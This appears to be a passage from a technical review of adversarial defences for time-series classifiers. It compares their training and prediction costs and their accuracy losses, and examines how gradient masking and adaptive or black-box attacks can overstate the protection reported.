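Attacking only part of the training data also shortens adversarial training. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) does this with images. On CIFAR-100, ordinary training took 8.1 minutes and full PGD training took 36.6. Selecting 20% of the examples to attack took 16.0 minutes, about twice the ordinary time, and the paper reports higher robust accuracy than with full PGD training. For time series, attacking a fifth of the examples with seven steps should take about 2.4 times as long as ordinary training (1 + 0.2 × 7), plus the time needed to select them.

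Adversarial fine-tuning, the two-stage procedure from the crystal collimator study, uses the attack only after ordinary training. If ordinary training takes 1,000 epochs and fine-tuning takes 50 more with seven attack steps, then by the formula those 50 epochs take as long as 400 ordinary ones. The whole procedure therefore takes 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, whereas seven-step adversarial training from the start would take 8 times as long.

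*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* reports no training times, so any saving in training time is an inference. It uses a small network with two convolutional layers, and the full dataset has only 1,689 labelled examples. Each example has two channels, and the attacker may add one perturbation shared by both channels and a smaller one to each channel separately.

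| Limit on shared and separate perturbations | Robust accuracy before fine-tuning | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| 0.20 and 0.04 | 39.2% | 57.8% |

The limits are in units of each channel's standard deviation, so the middle row is close to Han's limit of 0.1. The paper gives no figures for its remark that fine-tuning beat adversarial training from the start. Even so, these results make fine-tuning the most promising low-compute alternative to an ensemble for time series, because it starts from a network the user may already have.

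Fine-tuning can also use a one-step attack. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) fine-tuned pretrained image networks with FGSM and with seven-step PGD. FGSM took a quarter of the time on average, which matches the formula's ratio of 2 to 8. Its robustness was close to PGD's at the standard limits.

### Reusing earlier results to choose a network

Kocal, Gungor and colleagues (2025), in *ReLATE+*, save time in a different way. They don't make a network more robust; they try to find one that already is, without testing every candidate:

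1. In advance, train 14 kinds of network on a collection of datasets, attack them and record the results.
2. When a new dataset arrives, estimate how much of it an attacker has altered, and by what type of attack.
3. Find the most similar dataset in the collection.
4. Train the three kinds of network that did best on that dataset, and keep the best of the three.

They report that this reduces computation by 77.68% on average. The baseline is training and attacking all 14 networks on the new dataset, not adversarial training. If every network took equally long to train, training three instead of 14 would alone save 79%, so the reported saving mostly reflects the smaller number of networks. The detailed results give a slightly lower average of 76.67%, from total savings of 81.07% on clean data, 73.21% on fully attacked data and 75.73% on partly attacked data. The sentence that should give the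 overall figure still contains the placeholder "X%". *ReLATE* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) had reported a saving of 81.2% for an earlier version, against the same kind of baseline.

The method takes longer than training a single network, because it trains three and building the collection requires far more training. Across six datasets of movement recordings, the attack success rate on fully attacked data was 16.3 percentage points lower for the chosen network than for a random choice, and 1.9 points higher than for the best of the 14 networks. The chosen network can still be vulnerable. On UWaveGestureLibrary, attacks on it succeeded 42.9% of the time.

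### What each prediction costs

A classifier is trained once but may make millions of predictions after it is deployed. Han gives no prediction times, so we have to compare the defences by how many times a network must process each series.

| Defence | Network passes per prediction |
|---|---|
| None, distillation or adversarial training | 1 |
| One augmentation, or the Shuffle Defence | 1, plus the augmentation |
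| Average Defence | 6 |
| Certified voting with 1,000 noisy copies | 1,000 |
| The same with five masks per copy | 5,000 |
| Certified voting with 100,000 noisy copies | 100,000 |

The Average Defence also keeps six sets of weights in memory. If Han's InceptionTime is an average of five networks, each prediction needs 30 passes, compared with five for the undefended model. The passes can run in parallel on a large graphics card, but on a wearable heart monitor the extra passes would use more battery or delay the result.

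The Average Defence trains faster than Han's 40-step adversarial training but predicts more slowly, and by a rough estimate its extra prediction time exceeds the training time saved after about 4.7 million predictions. A monitor that classifies one heartbeat per second would reach that number in 54 days. This estimate assumes 500 training series, 1,000 epochs and a backward pass that takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so an ordinary training run takes as long as 1.5 million forward passes. The 40-step training took 15.6 ordinary training runs longer than the Average Defence, or about 23 million forward passes, while the Average Defence's ensemble uses five extra passes per prediction. The ensemble takes longer than one-step adversarial training both to train and to run.

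Certified voting, by contrast, adds little training time but a lot of prediction time. Training with Gaussian noise took Han 7% longer than ordinary training. In this example, 1,500 predictions with 1,000 copies each would use as much computation as all of ordinary training. With 100,000 copies each, 15 predictions would use that much.

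## How much accuracy on untouched data is lost?

Each of Han's five augmentations lowers natural accuracy by 1 to 7 percentage points when used alone on InceptionTime. The Shuffle Defence lowers it by about 20 points, while the Average Defence raises it by 1.6. The table lists Han's natural accuracies and training times, with ordinary training time set to 1.

| Defence | Training time, InceptionTime | Accuracy, InceptionTime | Change in points | Accuracy, ResNet18 | Change in points |
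|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 82.3% | – | 80.7% | – |
| Gaussian filtering | 1.13 | 81.3% | −1.0 | – | – |
| Random zeroing | 1.06 | 77.9% | −4.4 | – | – |
| Jitter | 1.07 | 77.3% | −5.0 | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | 1.07 | 75.9% | −6.4 | – | – |
| Segment zeroing | 1.14 | 75.2% | −7.1 | – | – |
| Shuffle Defence | 1.26 | 62.1% | −20.2 | 61.8% | −18.9 |
| Distillation | 3.1 | 80.8% | −1.5 | 79.5% | −1.2 |
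| Adversarial training | 22 | 80.7% | −1.6 | 80.0% | −0.7 |
| Average Defence | 6.5 | 83.9% | +1.6 | 85.6% | +4.9 |

Among the single augmentations, a longer training time does not mean higher accuracy. Segment zeroing is the slowest and least accurate. Gaussian filtering takes almost as long but loses only one point of accuracy, while random zeroing is the fastest and second most accurate. Segment zeroing takes only about 8% longer than random zeroing, so accuracy matters more than time when choosing between the single augmentations.

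The larger choice is between one network, which needs less compute but loses accuracy, and six networks, which together gain accuracy. Filtering nearly avoids this trade-off, but Han doesn't report its robust accuracy. Han also reports no spread for any of these figures, so a one-point loss could be partly chance.

F1 falls further than accuracy for most of the augmentations. It is 0.7 points below accuracy without a defence, 1.7 points below with jitter and 2.8 points below with the Shuffle Defence. Han does not specify whether F1 is an average over the classes. If it is, the extra errors fall disproportionately on the rarer classes, which are often the important ones in medical data.

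### How common must attacks be to justify the loss?

A defence that lowers natural accuracy pays off only if attacks are common enough. If an attacker alters a share $q$ of the inputs, overall accuracy is

$$(1-q) \times \text{natural accuracy} + q \times \text{robust accuracy}$$

On InceptionTime under PGD, the Shuffle Defence loses 20.2 points of accuracy on untouched series and gains 10.6 on attacked ones. Its overall accuracy is higher than the undefended network's only if at least 66% of inputs are attacked. For adversarial training, the threshold is 14%. The Average Defence improves accuracy on both kinds of series, so it beats the undefended network whatever share is attacked. On ResNet18, the Shuffle Defence lowers accuracy on both.

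The same calculation applies to the single augmentations. If an attacker alters one input in ten, an augmentation must gain nine points of robust accuracy to make up for each point of natural accuracy it loses. Jitter would have to raise robust accuracy from 43.7% to about 89%, but its accuracy without an attack is only 77.3%. Random zeroing, Gaussian noise and segment zeroing would also need robust accuracy higher than their accuracy without an attack. Filtering would need about 53%, which is at least possible.

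The Shuffle Defence's threshold is 66% if all errors are equally harmful. It falls to 16% if an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one.

### Why does the Shuffle Defence lose 20 points?

No operation in the Shuffle Defence lowers accuracy by more than 7.1 points when used alone. If the defence's network handled each of the six options as well as the network that Han trained for that option, it would classify 78.3% of untouched series correctly, but it actually classifies 62.1%. The random choice at prediction therefore explains about 4 of the 20 points lost, and the other 16 come from making one network handle all six options.

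The network must do very badly on some options. Even if it matched the undefended network's 82.3% on intact series, its accuracy on the other five options would average only 58%, compared with 77.5% for the dedicated networks. This is unlikely to be due to chance, since the loss is almost as large on ResNet18.

Han reports the Shuffle Defence's loss of accuracy on untouched data but doesn't explain it. Han says single augmentations lower accuracy because they alter the series and add randomness, which a network can't fully make up for even when it is trained together with its augmentation layer. That probably applies to the Shuffle Defence too, but it doesn't explain why the combination is so much less accurate than the single augmentations.

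One possible cause of the lost accuracy is that the layer's options need conflicting network weights. Rapid changes are useful in an intact series but misleading in a jittered one, and the network has no direct information about which option the layer picked.

The timing of the switches may make this worse. Han describes the layer as choosing one method for each epoch, so the network may train only on zeroed series in one epoch and only on filtered series in the next. Its final weights would then suit the last few methods used better than the rest. Choosing a method separately for each series would avoid this.

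Another possible explanation is batch normalisation, a step inside networks such as ResNet that rescales values by their mean and variance. It uses the mean and variance of the current batch during training, but running averages from recent training batches at prediction. Random zeroing halves the average squared value of a standardised series, while jitter raises it by a quarter, so averages collected under one would be wrong for the other. A network trained with a single augmentation does not have this problem.

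Fixing the trained network's layer to each of the six options in turn and measuring the accuracy would narrow down the possible causes without new training. If accuracy is high only for the options used last in training, the timing or the running averages are the cause. If it is low for all six, conflicting weights are more likely.

The Average Defence contains the same six options and reaches 83.9% accuracy. That is 5.6 points above the average of its members and 1.6 points above its best member, the network trained without augmentation. Separate weights avoid the conflict, and averaging cancels some of the remaining errors.

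Older results with synthetic training series show a similar benefit from averaging. *Deep learning for time series classification* (2020) found no significant gain for a single ResNet over the whole UCR archive (p > 0.41), although some datasets improved drastically. *Data augmentation using synthetic data for time series classification* (2018) found a significant gain from using synthetic series, made with dynamic time warping, as part of an ensemble.

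### The same operations used only in training

Most research on augmentation aims to raise ordinary accuracy. It adds altered copies to the training set alongside the originals and leaves the test series unchanged. The table combines two such studies. Iwana and Uchida tested all 128 UCR datasets, and Gao and colleagues tested 15, one of each type in the archive. Neither tested random or segment zeroing. The closest operation is slicing, which cuts points off the ends of a series. Iwana and Uchida kept 90% of each series and stretched it back to its original length.

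| Network | Datasets | No augmentation | Jitter | Scaling | Slicing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 128 | 70.2% | 70.5% | 70.2% | 70.0% |
| VGG | 128 | 73.0% | 74.2% | 73.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet | 128 | 81.4% | 80.9% | 81.9% | 81.5% |
| LSTM | 128 | 53.5% | 54.7% | 53.7% | 52.4% |
| BLSTM | 128 | 62.5% | 60.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |
| LSTM-FCN | 128 | 81.5% | 79.2% | 80.7% | 80.3% |
| ResNet | 15 | 85.0% | 84.0% | 84.2% | 85.2% |
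| LSTM-FCN | 15 | 82.4% | 78.2% | 79.8% | 82.1% |

(The MLP is a plain network that ignores the order of the points, VGG is a convolutional design from image recognition, and BLSTM is a recurrent network that reads the series in both directions. Gao and colleagues call their second network an LSTM, but it has the convolutional branch of an LSTM-FCN.)

In Iwana and Uchida's tests, jitter significantly lowered the accuracy of BLSTM and LSTM-FCN and made no significant difference to the other four networks. Scaling had no significant effect on any network at the 5% level. Slicing significantly raised VGG's accuracy, by 3.3 points.

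Gao and colleagues also ranked 20 options, including no augmentation, on each dataset, with lower ranks being better. On ResNet, the average rank was 9.1 for no augmentation, 10.7 for scaling, 11.0 for jitter and 11.4 for slicing. Slicing had a slightly higher average accuracy than no augmentation but a worse average rank, so its gains came from a few datasets. On LSTM-FCN, the average rank was 8.9 for no augmentation, 10.2 for scaling, 13.3 for jitter and 11.3 for slicing.

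Accuracy gains are small even for the operations that Gao and colleagues recommend first. Cutting a series into segments and shuffling them raised average accuracy by 0.3 to 1.2 points, depending on the version and the network, although they give the improvement as 3–5% in their recommendations.

The ranking of augmentations depends on the type of data. On ResNet, Iwana and Uchida ranked jitter first of 13 options for the six ECG datasets and scaling first for the 17 motion datasets. For the 32 datasets of object outlines, jitter was not in the top five and using no augmentation ranked second. The rankings also differ between networks, and some data types have very few datasets, so these results are a weak guide to a new problem.

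### What strength and prediction-time use change

Han's accuracy losses are mostly larger than these because the augmentations are stronger and also alter the series that the network classifies.

Iwana and Uchida rescaled each dataset to give training values from −1 to 1, then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. If a standardised series spans four to six standard deviations, that is equivalent to a noise standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.09 on Han's scale. Han's Gaussian noise, at 0.3, is three to five times as strong, and Han's jitter, at 0.5, is six to eight times as strong.

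Very strong noise can do little harm to accuracy if it is added only to the training set. In *Data Augmentation for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, Ilbert, Hoang and Zhang (2024) added noisy copies to the training sets of 13 multichannel datasets, with noise of one, three or five times each channel's standard deviation. InceptionTime's average accuracy was 78.0% without noise and 77.1%, 76.1% and 76.2% at the three strengths. Even the strongest noise, more than 16 times as strong as Han's Gaussian noise, lowered accuracy by less than two points.

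This comparison is hard to interpret because Ilbert and colleagues added copies only until every class was as large as the largest, so datasets with balanced classes received few or none. FingerMovements, a set of brain recordings, is almost perfectly balanced, yet accuracy on it fell from 53.2% to between 47.8% and 50.4% in the three noise conditions. The few noisy copies added can hardly have caused that drop, so differences of several points on one dataset may be due to chance.

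The reported average relative improvement for InceptionTime is 0.56%, but that figure is based on the best of five augmentations for each dataset, chosen after the test results were known. A user who had to choose an augmentation in advance would probably do worse.

Altering a series at prediction time reduces accuracy in a different way, because it can remove information that training cannot recover. Suppose two equally common classes differ by 0.5 at a single point and are otherwise identical. Without noise, a classifier can separate them perfectly. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 at that point, even the best possible classifier mislabels 20% of series. If the classes differ by 0.5 at nine points instead, the noise partly averages out and the error rate falls to 0.6%.

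Han's single augmentations rely on one draw, so classifying several noisy copies of each series and combining the answers would recover some of this loss. In the certified models described earlier, accuracy on CricketX fell by only about four points when the noise rose from 0.1 to 1.6 standard deviations, because each prediction combined 1,000 copies.

The other remedy is to turn the augmentation off at prediction time, but a network trained only on altered series may do poorly on unaltered ones. The accuracy studies avoid this problem by keeping the original series in the training set.

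### Which signals each operation damages

Random zeroing removes half of a series and segment zeroing at most a quarter, yet segment zeroing reduces accuracy more. A likely reason is that segments can delete a short feature completely. If only ten consecutive points in a series of 300 identify the class, the network can do no better than chance when all ten are deleted. Random zeroing deletes all ten about once in 1,000 passes. Five randomly placed segments of 15 points delete all ten in about 10% of passes and at least one of them in about a third.

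*Data augmentation for learning predictive models on EEG* (2022) masked up to two seconds of brain recordings during training. This made non-REM sleep harder to recognise, possibly because the masks erased K-complexes and spindles, the brief waves that mark some of its stages. But with small training sets, masking improved accuracy in classifying imagined hand and foot movements by up to 20% in relative terms. People imagine the same movement for the whole trial, so the unmasked part still contains information about it.

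Gaussian noise, which hides the weak fast waves in brain recordings first, brought no reliable improvement on either task.

Noise can also resemble the signal that defines a class. In the Parkinson's data, Um and colleagues attribute jitter's failure to the rapid fluctuations it adds, which resemble dyskinesia, the involuntary movement that the network had to recognise. Cropping, which removed two thirds of each one-minute window, lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 73.6%. A cropped window may contain no symptom but still carry the symptom's label.

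Gaussian filtering lowers accuracy by only one point on average, which suggests that the slow shapes it leaves largely intact separate the classes in most UCR datasets. However, Han gives no results per dataset, so accuracy could have fallen much further on a few of them.

Because the filter weakens fast detail in the same way every time, a network can also learn to amplify what remains. That would keep accuracy high, but it would also amplify what remains of an attacker's perturbation, which may limit the filter's protection.

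### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Robustness and accuracy can conflict even with unlimited training data, when the most informative features are also the easiest to change. Suppose a series has 300 points that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Each point has a mean of 0.08 in class A and −0.08 in class B. The series also has a separate, clearly visible peak of height 1, which points up in 85% of class A and down in 85% of class B. An attacker can change each point by 0.1.

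| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the 300 points | 92% | 36% |
| Direction of the peak | 85% | 85% |
| Best combination for untouched data | 95% | 54% |

The average difference is tiny at each point, but over 300 points it adds up to strong evidence. An attacker can reverse this difference at every point within the limit of 0.1, which is far too small to flip the peak. Training for accuracy leads to the last classifier, and training for robustness leads towards the second. Moving from the last to the second lowers accuracy on untouched data by 10 points and raises accuracy under attack by 31. This trade-off remains however much data is used.

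The conflict disappears if the accurate features are also large. It can also be hidden when data is scarce, because a network may then learn small patterns that hold only in its training set, and making it ignore them improves accuracy on untouched series too. Scarce data is common in the UCR archive, where only 12 of the 128 datasets have more than 1,000 training series, according to Iwana and Uchida. Scarcity may explain why adversarial fine-tuning slightly raised clean accuracy in the crystal collimator study, and why noise raised TS2Vec's clean accuracy.

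Han's adversarial training lowered accuracy on untouched data by only 1.6 points for InceptionTime and 0.7 for ResNet18. Its attack steps appear to have been small, and if so, training against attacks that reach the full limit of 0.1 might lower accuracy more.

The Average Defence improves both natural and robust accuracy, but this does not rule out a trade-off between them, because there was no comparison with an average of six networks trained without augmentation. If that average were even more accurate on untouched series, it would mean that the augmentations reduce accuracy and that the gain from averaging hides the loss.

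## Do the gains hold against an attacker who allows for the augmentation?

Han does not show that the gains hold against an attacker who allows for the augmentation, and results on images suggest that much of a random layer's apparent protection disappears under a better attack. An attack can fail because no harmful perturbation exists within the limit, or because it misses one that does. Robust accuracy under a standard attack doesn't show which happened, so researchers use adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence.

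### Noisy gradients and how to average them

FGSM, BIM and PGD all follow the gradient, so they fail when a defence makes the gradient misleading, even though the network is as easy to fool as before. This is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on it. Its improved attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other one partly.

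Randomness at prediction is one source of masking, because the attack and the prediction use different draws. The remedy is to average the gradient over $m$ draws $r_1, \dots, r_m$ of the augmentation, a technique called expectation over transformation:

$$\nabla_X\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(A_r(X)),Y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_X\, L\big(f(A_{r_j}(X)),Y\big)$$

Suppose the gradient at a time point averages 1 but varies between random draws of the augmentation with a standard deviation of 2. A single draw gives the right sign 69% of the time. If every point is like this, FGSM moves 31% of the points the wrong way and achieves 38% of the possible rise in the loss. Averaging 30 draws against the same network gives the right sign 99.7% of the time and achieves 99% of the rise.

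Two of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke resemble Han's. One randomly resizes each image and pads it with zeros. Its designers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging over random draws lowered accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten. The other defence sets random values inside the network to zero, much as random zeroing does to the input. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step, but an attack that averaged ten draws at each step lowered accuracy to 0% at a limit of 0.031 per pixel.

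### When a long ordinary attack is enough

An iterated attack uses a new random draw at every step, so it already averages over draws to some extent. To test how much this averaging achieves, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated earlier attacks on random defences without the explicit averaging, but with adjusted step sizes and numbers of steps. (This is a different group from the Gao and colleagues who compared augmentations on UCR data.)

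| Defence | Averaging attack: steps × draws | Success rate | Ordinary attack: steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformations of the image | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random zeroing inside the network | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

Averaging over several noise draws at each step helped the attack only when the noise was large. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, on images with values from 0 to 1, an attack of 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded 40.3% of the time. The ordinary attack, with one draw per step, succeeded 34.8% of the time with the same amount of computation (1,000 steps). With a standard deviation of 0.25, the ordinary attack did well if it ran for long enough.

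Those two noise levels are 16 and 8 times the attack limit in that study. Han's jitter is 5 times the limit of 0.1, and random zeroing changes a standardised series by about 7 times the limit. By this rough comparison, Han's 1,000-step attacks may be nearly adequate if they compute their gradients through the augmentation layer.

At points where the noise dominates, 1,000 steps of 0.0005 would still fall short of the limit. If a single draw gives the right sign 55% of the time, those steps move the point by only about 0.05 in the harmful direction, half the limit. With normally distributed noise, averaging 30 draws per step would raise the 55% to about 75%, and the point would reach the limit.

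Iterative attacks may already remove the benefit of the Shuffle Defence's randomness. On ResNet18, the defence gains 9.1 points under one-step FGSM and nothing under PGD. This is uncertain, however, because it gains 6.1 points under BIM, which is nearly identical to PGD.

### Training with the augmentation weakens its protection

Gao and colleagues also argue that a random defence protects a network mostly by causing errors, and that the protection fades as the network learns to cope with the randomness. Their simplest example has one number per input. It is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the classifier uses its sign. The defence adds noise with a mean of 1. With a noise standard deviation of 1 and an attack limit of 0.5, their formulas give these figures:

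| Classifier | Correct, no attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise added, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The defence seems to help on the robustness measure Gao and colleagues use (last column), until voting removes its effect. It never helps on the more usual measure (third column). The apparent gain arises because the noise has already caused errors on many borderline inputs, so the remaining correct answers are harder to overturn.

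The Shuffle Defence on ResNet18 shows the same pattern. Under PGD, it still correctly classifies about 78% of the series it gets right without an attack, compared with 61% for the undefended network, but it gets fewer series right overall.

In their image experiments, Gao and colleagues combined up to six random transformations and attacked networks before and after fine-tuning on transformed images. Fine-tuning raised accuracy above 90% but brought the attack's success rate close to 100%. Han trains every network together with its augmentation layer, the condition in which the random transformations protected least. Training on noise can still produce real robustness, as the certified radii on CBF and CricketX suggest, but measuring it requires a proof or a strong attack.

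### An attacker who tries again

A random defence is also weaker if the attacker can submit the same series repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. If the defence labels an attacked series correctly with probability $p$ on each pass, the probability that it does so on all $N$ passes is $p^N$. With $p$ = 0.9, this falls to 35% after ten passes.

The Shuffle Defence is particularly exposed to repeated submissions. If it labels a series correctly under only five of its six options, it labels all of ten submissions correctly just 16% of the time, so the attacker may not need to alter the series.

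Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, recommend avoiding randomness where possible. They fixed the random numbers in three random image defences so that each prediction used the same noise. Two stayed about as robust as before, although one of them, randomised smoothing, needed about five noisy copies per prediction. The third, which removes noise from images with a generative model, dropped from 88% to 67% robust accuracy with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three patterns matched the original.

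So most of the protection in these defences came from combining predictions or removing noise, and very little came from unpredictability. Han's layers could easily be tested the same way, by fixing their random numbers. But a fixed random-zeroing mask would always delete the same half of the series, so a classifier with one mask could perform much worse than one that rotates between several.

### Han's theorem about misaligned gradients

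Han's theoretical case for the augmentation layer rests on an attack step that no longer lines up with the gradient. If the perturbation $\delta$ is small, the network's output under draw $A_t$ changes by approximately

$$f(A_t(X+\delta)) - f(A_t(X)) \approx \nabla f(A_t(X)) \cdot \nabla A_t \cdot \delta$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the network's gradient with respect to its own input, and $\nabla A_t$ describes how the layer's output changes with the series. The attacker computed $\delta$ on an earlier pass with a different draw, so Han sets $\delta$ proportional to $\nabla f(A_{t-1}(X))$. Without a layer, the attacker's gradient and the network's gradient are the same vector, so their product is as large as vectors of that length allow. With the layer, the two gradients differ, and Han concludes that the output changes less.

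The attacker in the proof is weak because it uses only one draw and computes $\delta$ from the network's gradient without passing that gradient back through the layer. An attacker who knows the defence can correct both weaknesses.

Let $G$ be the gradient through the layer for one draw, with average $\bar G$ over all draws and total variance $V$. An attacker who averages $n$ draws and takes a step of Euclidean length $\rho$ raises the loss on a new draw by about

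$$\frac{\rho\,\lVert \bar G \rVert}{\sqrt{1 + V/(n\lVert \bar G \rVert^2)}}$$

The misalignment is the term in the denominator that shrinks as the number of draws $n$ grows. For random zeroing, $V$ equals $\lVert \bar G \rVert^2$ if the network's own gradient barely changes between masks. An attack using one draw then has 71% of the fully averaged attack's effect, and an attack using ten draws has 95%.

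Any remaining robustness must come from a smaller average gradient $\bar G$, but the proof does not establish its size. The proof compares a network trained behind the layer with one trained without it, and their gradients may have quite different lengths. If the augmented network's gradient were twice as long, an attack half as well aligned with it would do as much damage per unit of attack length as before.

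This argument doesn't show that Gaussian filtering, which has no randomness, protects against an attacker who allows for it. In the proof, a mismatch arises only if the attacker leaves the filter out, and the attacker can include it because a weighted average has a simple, exact gradient.

### What Han's attacks and baseline leave open

The paper does not state whether its six attacks compute gradients through the augmentation layer, and it does not mention averaging over draws. The public code should settle both questions. If the attacks bypassed the layer, the robust accuracies would be more like results for transferred perturbations than results for a white-box attack.

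The adversarial training baseline may be too weak, since the paper gives neither the step size nor the perturbation limit for its training attack. Athalye and colleagues showed how much the training attack can matter with an existing image defence, which combined adversarial training with a new pixel encoding but trained against an attack that handled the encoding poorly. Its reported robust accuracy was 80%, but a better attack lowered this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% for adversarial training without the encoding.

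Han's settings for C&W raise another doubt, because they fix the attack's balancing constant at 0.00001, whereas the attack normally searches for the best value for each input. With a constant this small, the attack either hardly tries to change the label or hardly limits the perturbation's size, depending on which of these two goals the constant weights.

### Warning signs in the published numbers

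Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking. Few of them can be checked in the time-series studies:

| Warning sign | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does more damage than an iterated one | Sarkar and colleagues on CricketX; by 0.3 points for Han's distillation under BIM |
| A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one | Han has no black-box test |
| Even an enormous perturbation limit leaves some accuracy | Han uses one limit |
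| A larger limit does not make the attack more successful | Han uses one limit |
| Random search finds perturbations that gradient attacks miss | Han has no random search |

On CricketX, Sarkar and colleagues report 75.9% accuracy under FGSM and 76.4% under BIM for their best training method. This is suspicious because BIM searches more carefully than FGSM and should do at least as much damage. When it does less, the reason is often a misleading gradient.

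The reversal may have causes other than masking, however. CricketX has 390 test series, so the difference is only two series (298 correct against 296), and the other seven datasets show the normal order. The perturbations were also made for a different ResNet, and an iterated attack can fit that network so closely that its perturbations transfer less well than cruder ones. If the attack never used the defended network's gradient, a misleading gradient can't explain its failure. The reversal is therefore weak evidence of masking, and the 76% accuracy is equally weak evidence of white-box robustness.

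More worryingly, 1,000 steps of PGD did barely more damage than a single FGSM step to Han's undefended ResNet18, leaving 49.5% accuracy rather than 50.0%. In the older study by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, BIM, which is also iterative, did considerably more damage than FGSM. Han's perturbation limit of 0.1 may be tiny on some unstandardised datasets, where every attack would fail. Or the networks may have become so confident over 1,000 epochs of training that the loss gradient was almost zero, which would stall the attack. Either problem could affect the defended networks as well.

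The Average Defence also has features that preceded failures on images. The designers of the ensemble that *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-tested had attacked it with BIM, PGD and a close variant. Their figures put it ahead of an adversarially trained network, which the re-test called fairly unlikely. Improving the attack in stages gave these results at a limit of 0.01:

| Attack on the ensemble | Accuracy left |
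|---|---|
| As originally reported | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| The same, with 50 steps | 20% |
| The same, with 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Followed by a different type of attack | 5% |
| The different attack repeated | 0% |

Han's attacks use many more steps than the original attacks in this example, so an equally large collapse is unlikely. But the example shows how much step size and repetition can matter.

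Even if none of the five warning signs of masking appeared, the gains might not be real. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that the signs don't cover every case of masking, although researchers had begun to treat them as a sufficient test.

### Attacks that need no gradient

A black-box attack avoids misleading gradients because it uses only the model's outputs. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider it the more realistic threat, since few attackers can see inside the model. In *An Adversarial Attack Method for Multivariate Time Series Classification Based on AdvGAN*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) train a generator network to produce perturbations, partly because a white-box attacker needs the model's parameters and gradients.

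*Score-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Using Simulated Annealing* (2024) describes a method that would be easy to run against an augmentation layer:

1. Move every point of the series up or down by the full limit, with random signs.
2. Choose a stretch of the series and replace its signs with new random ones.
3. Keep the change if it reduces the margin, which is the confidence in the original class minus the highest confidence in any other.
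4. Occasionally keep a change that increases the margin, to escape dead ends.
5. Repeat with shorter stretches until the margin falls below zero.

The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time against InceptionTime on four UCR datasets, with perturbation limits from 0.05 to 0.15. A random layer would make the margin noisy, so the attacker would have to average the results of several queries at each step.

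The attack does show one of the warning signs, because on a gesture dataset it was more successful with a limit of 0.2 than with 0.3. It always moves every point by the full limit, so at 0.3 it never tries the perturbations that worked at 0.2. Keeping the best result from all smaller limits would fix this fault in the search.

The same study proposes a defence that amounts to gradient masking for black-box attackers. It divides the margin into intervals of 0.05 and reverses the direction of change within each. If the true margin falls from 0.64 to 0.61, the reported one rises from 0.61 to 0.64, so the attacker rejects a useful change. This stopped up to 91.24% of the attacks. But the defence is designed to keep the predicted labels unchanged, so a perturbation that fooled the classifier before still fools it. The defence doesn't affect an attacker who finds such a perturbation another way,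 such as with a substitute network.

### What a fair test would include

A convincing test of Han's defences would need seven things, most of them cheap compared with training:

1. **Several perturbation limits.** Accuracy at 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and upwards should fall steadily. If the limit is at least as large as the biggest value in any series, an attacker can flatten them all to zero, so no deterministic classifier should score above the share of its largest class.
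2. **Averaged gradients.** *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends first fixing the randomness and checking that the attack works, then restoring it gradually. The attack should pass through the layer and, for the Average Defence, through all six networks. The number of draws and steps should increase until accuracy stops falling.
3. **A black-box attack.** If it breaks series that the white-box attack leaves intact, the white-box attack is too weak.
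4. **Smooth perturbations.** The FFT attack from Li and colleagues favours fast waves, and *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* confines its perturbations to high frequencies to make them less visible. Gaussian filtering removes these most easily. A test of the filter should build perturbations from waves of 20 points or longer, at least 68% of which pass through Han's version.
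5. **The worst result for each series.** Two attacks might each leave 60 of 100 series correct but break different ones, so that only 20 survive both. Han reports each attack separately, so the Average Defence's accuracy against all six together could be well below its lowest single figure of 54.3%.
6. **Repeated runs.** Each defence needs several training runs from different random starts, with the spread reported. Random defences also need several passes per attacked series, with separate scores for the average pass and for an attacker who needs only one success.
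7. **Rivals with equal training time.** The Average Defence should face the two rivals suggested earlier, six plain networks and a small ensemble of adversarially trained ones. The adversarial training should use the full limit of 0.1.

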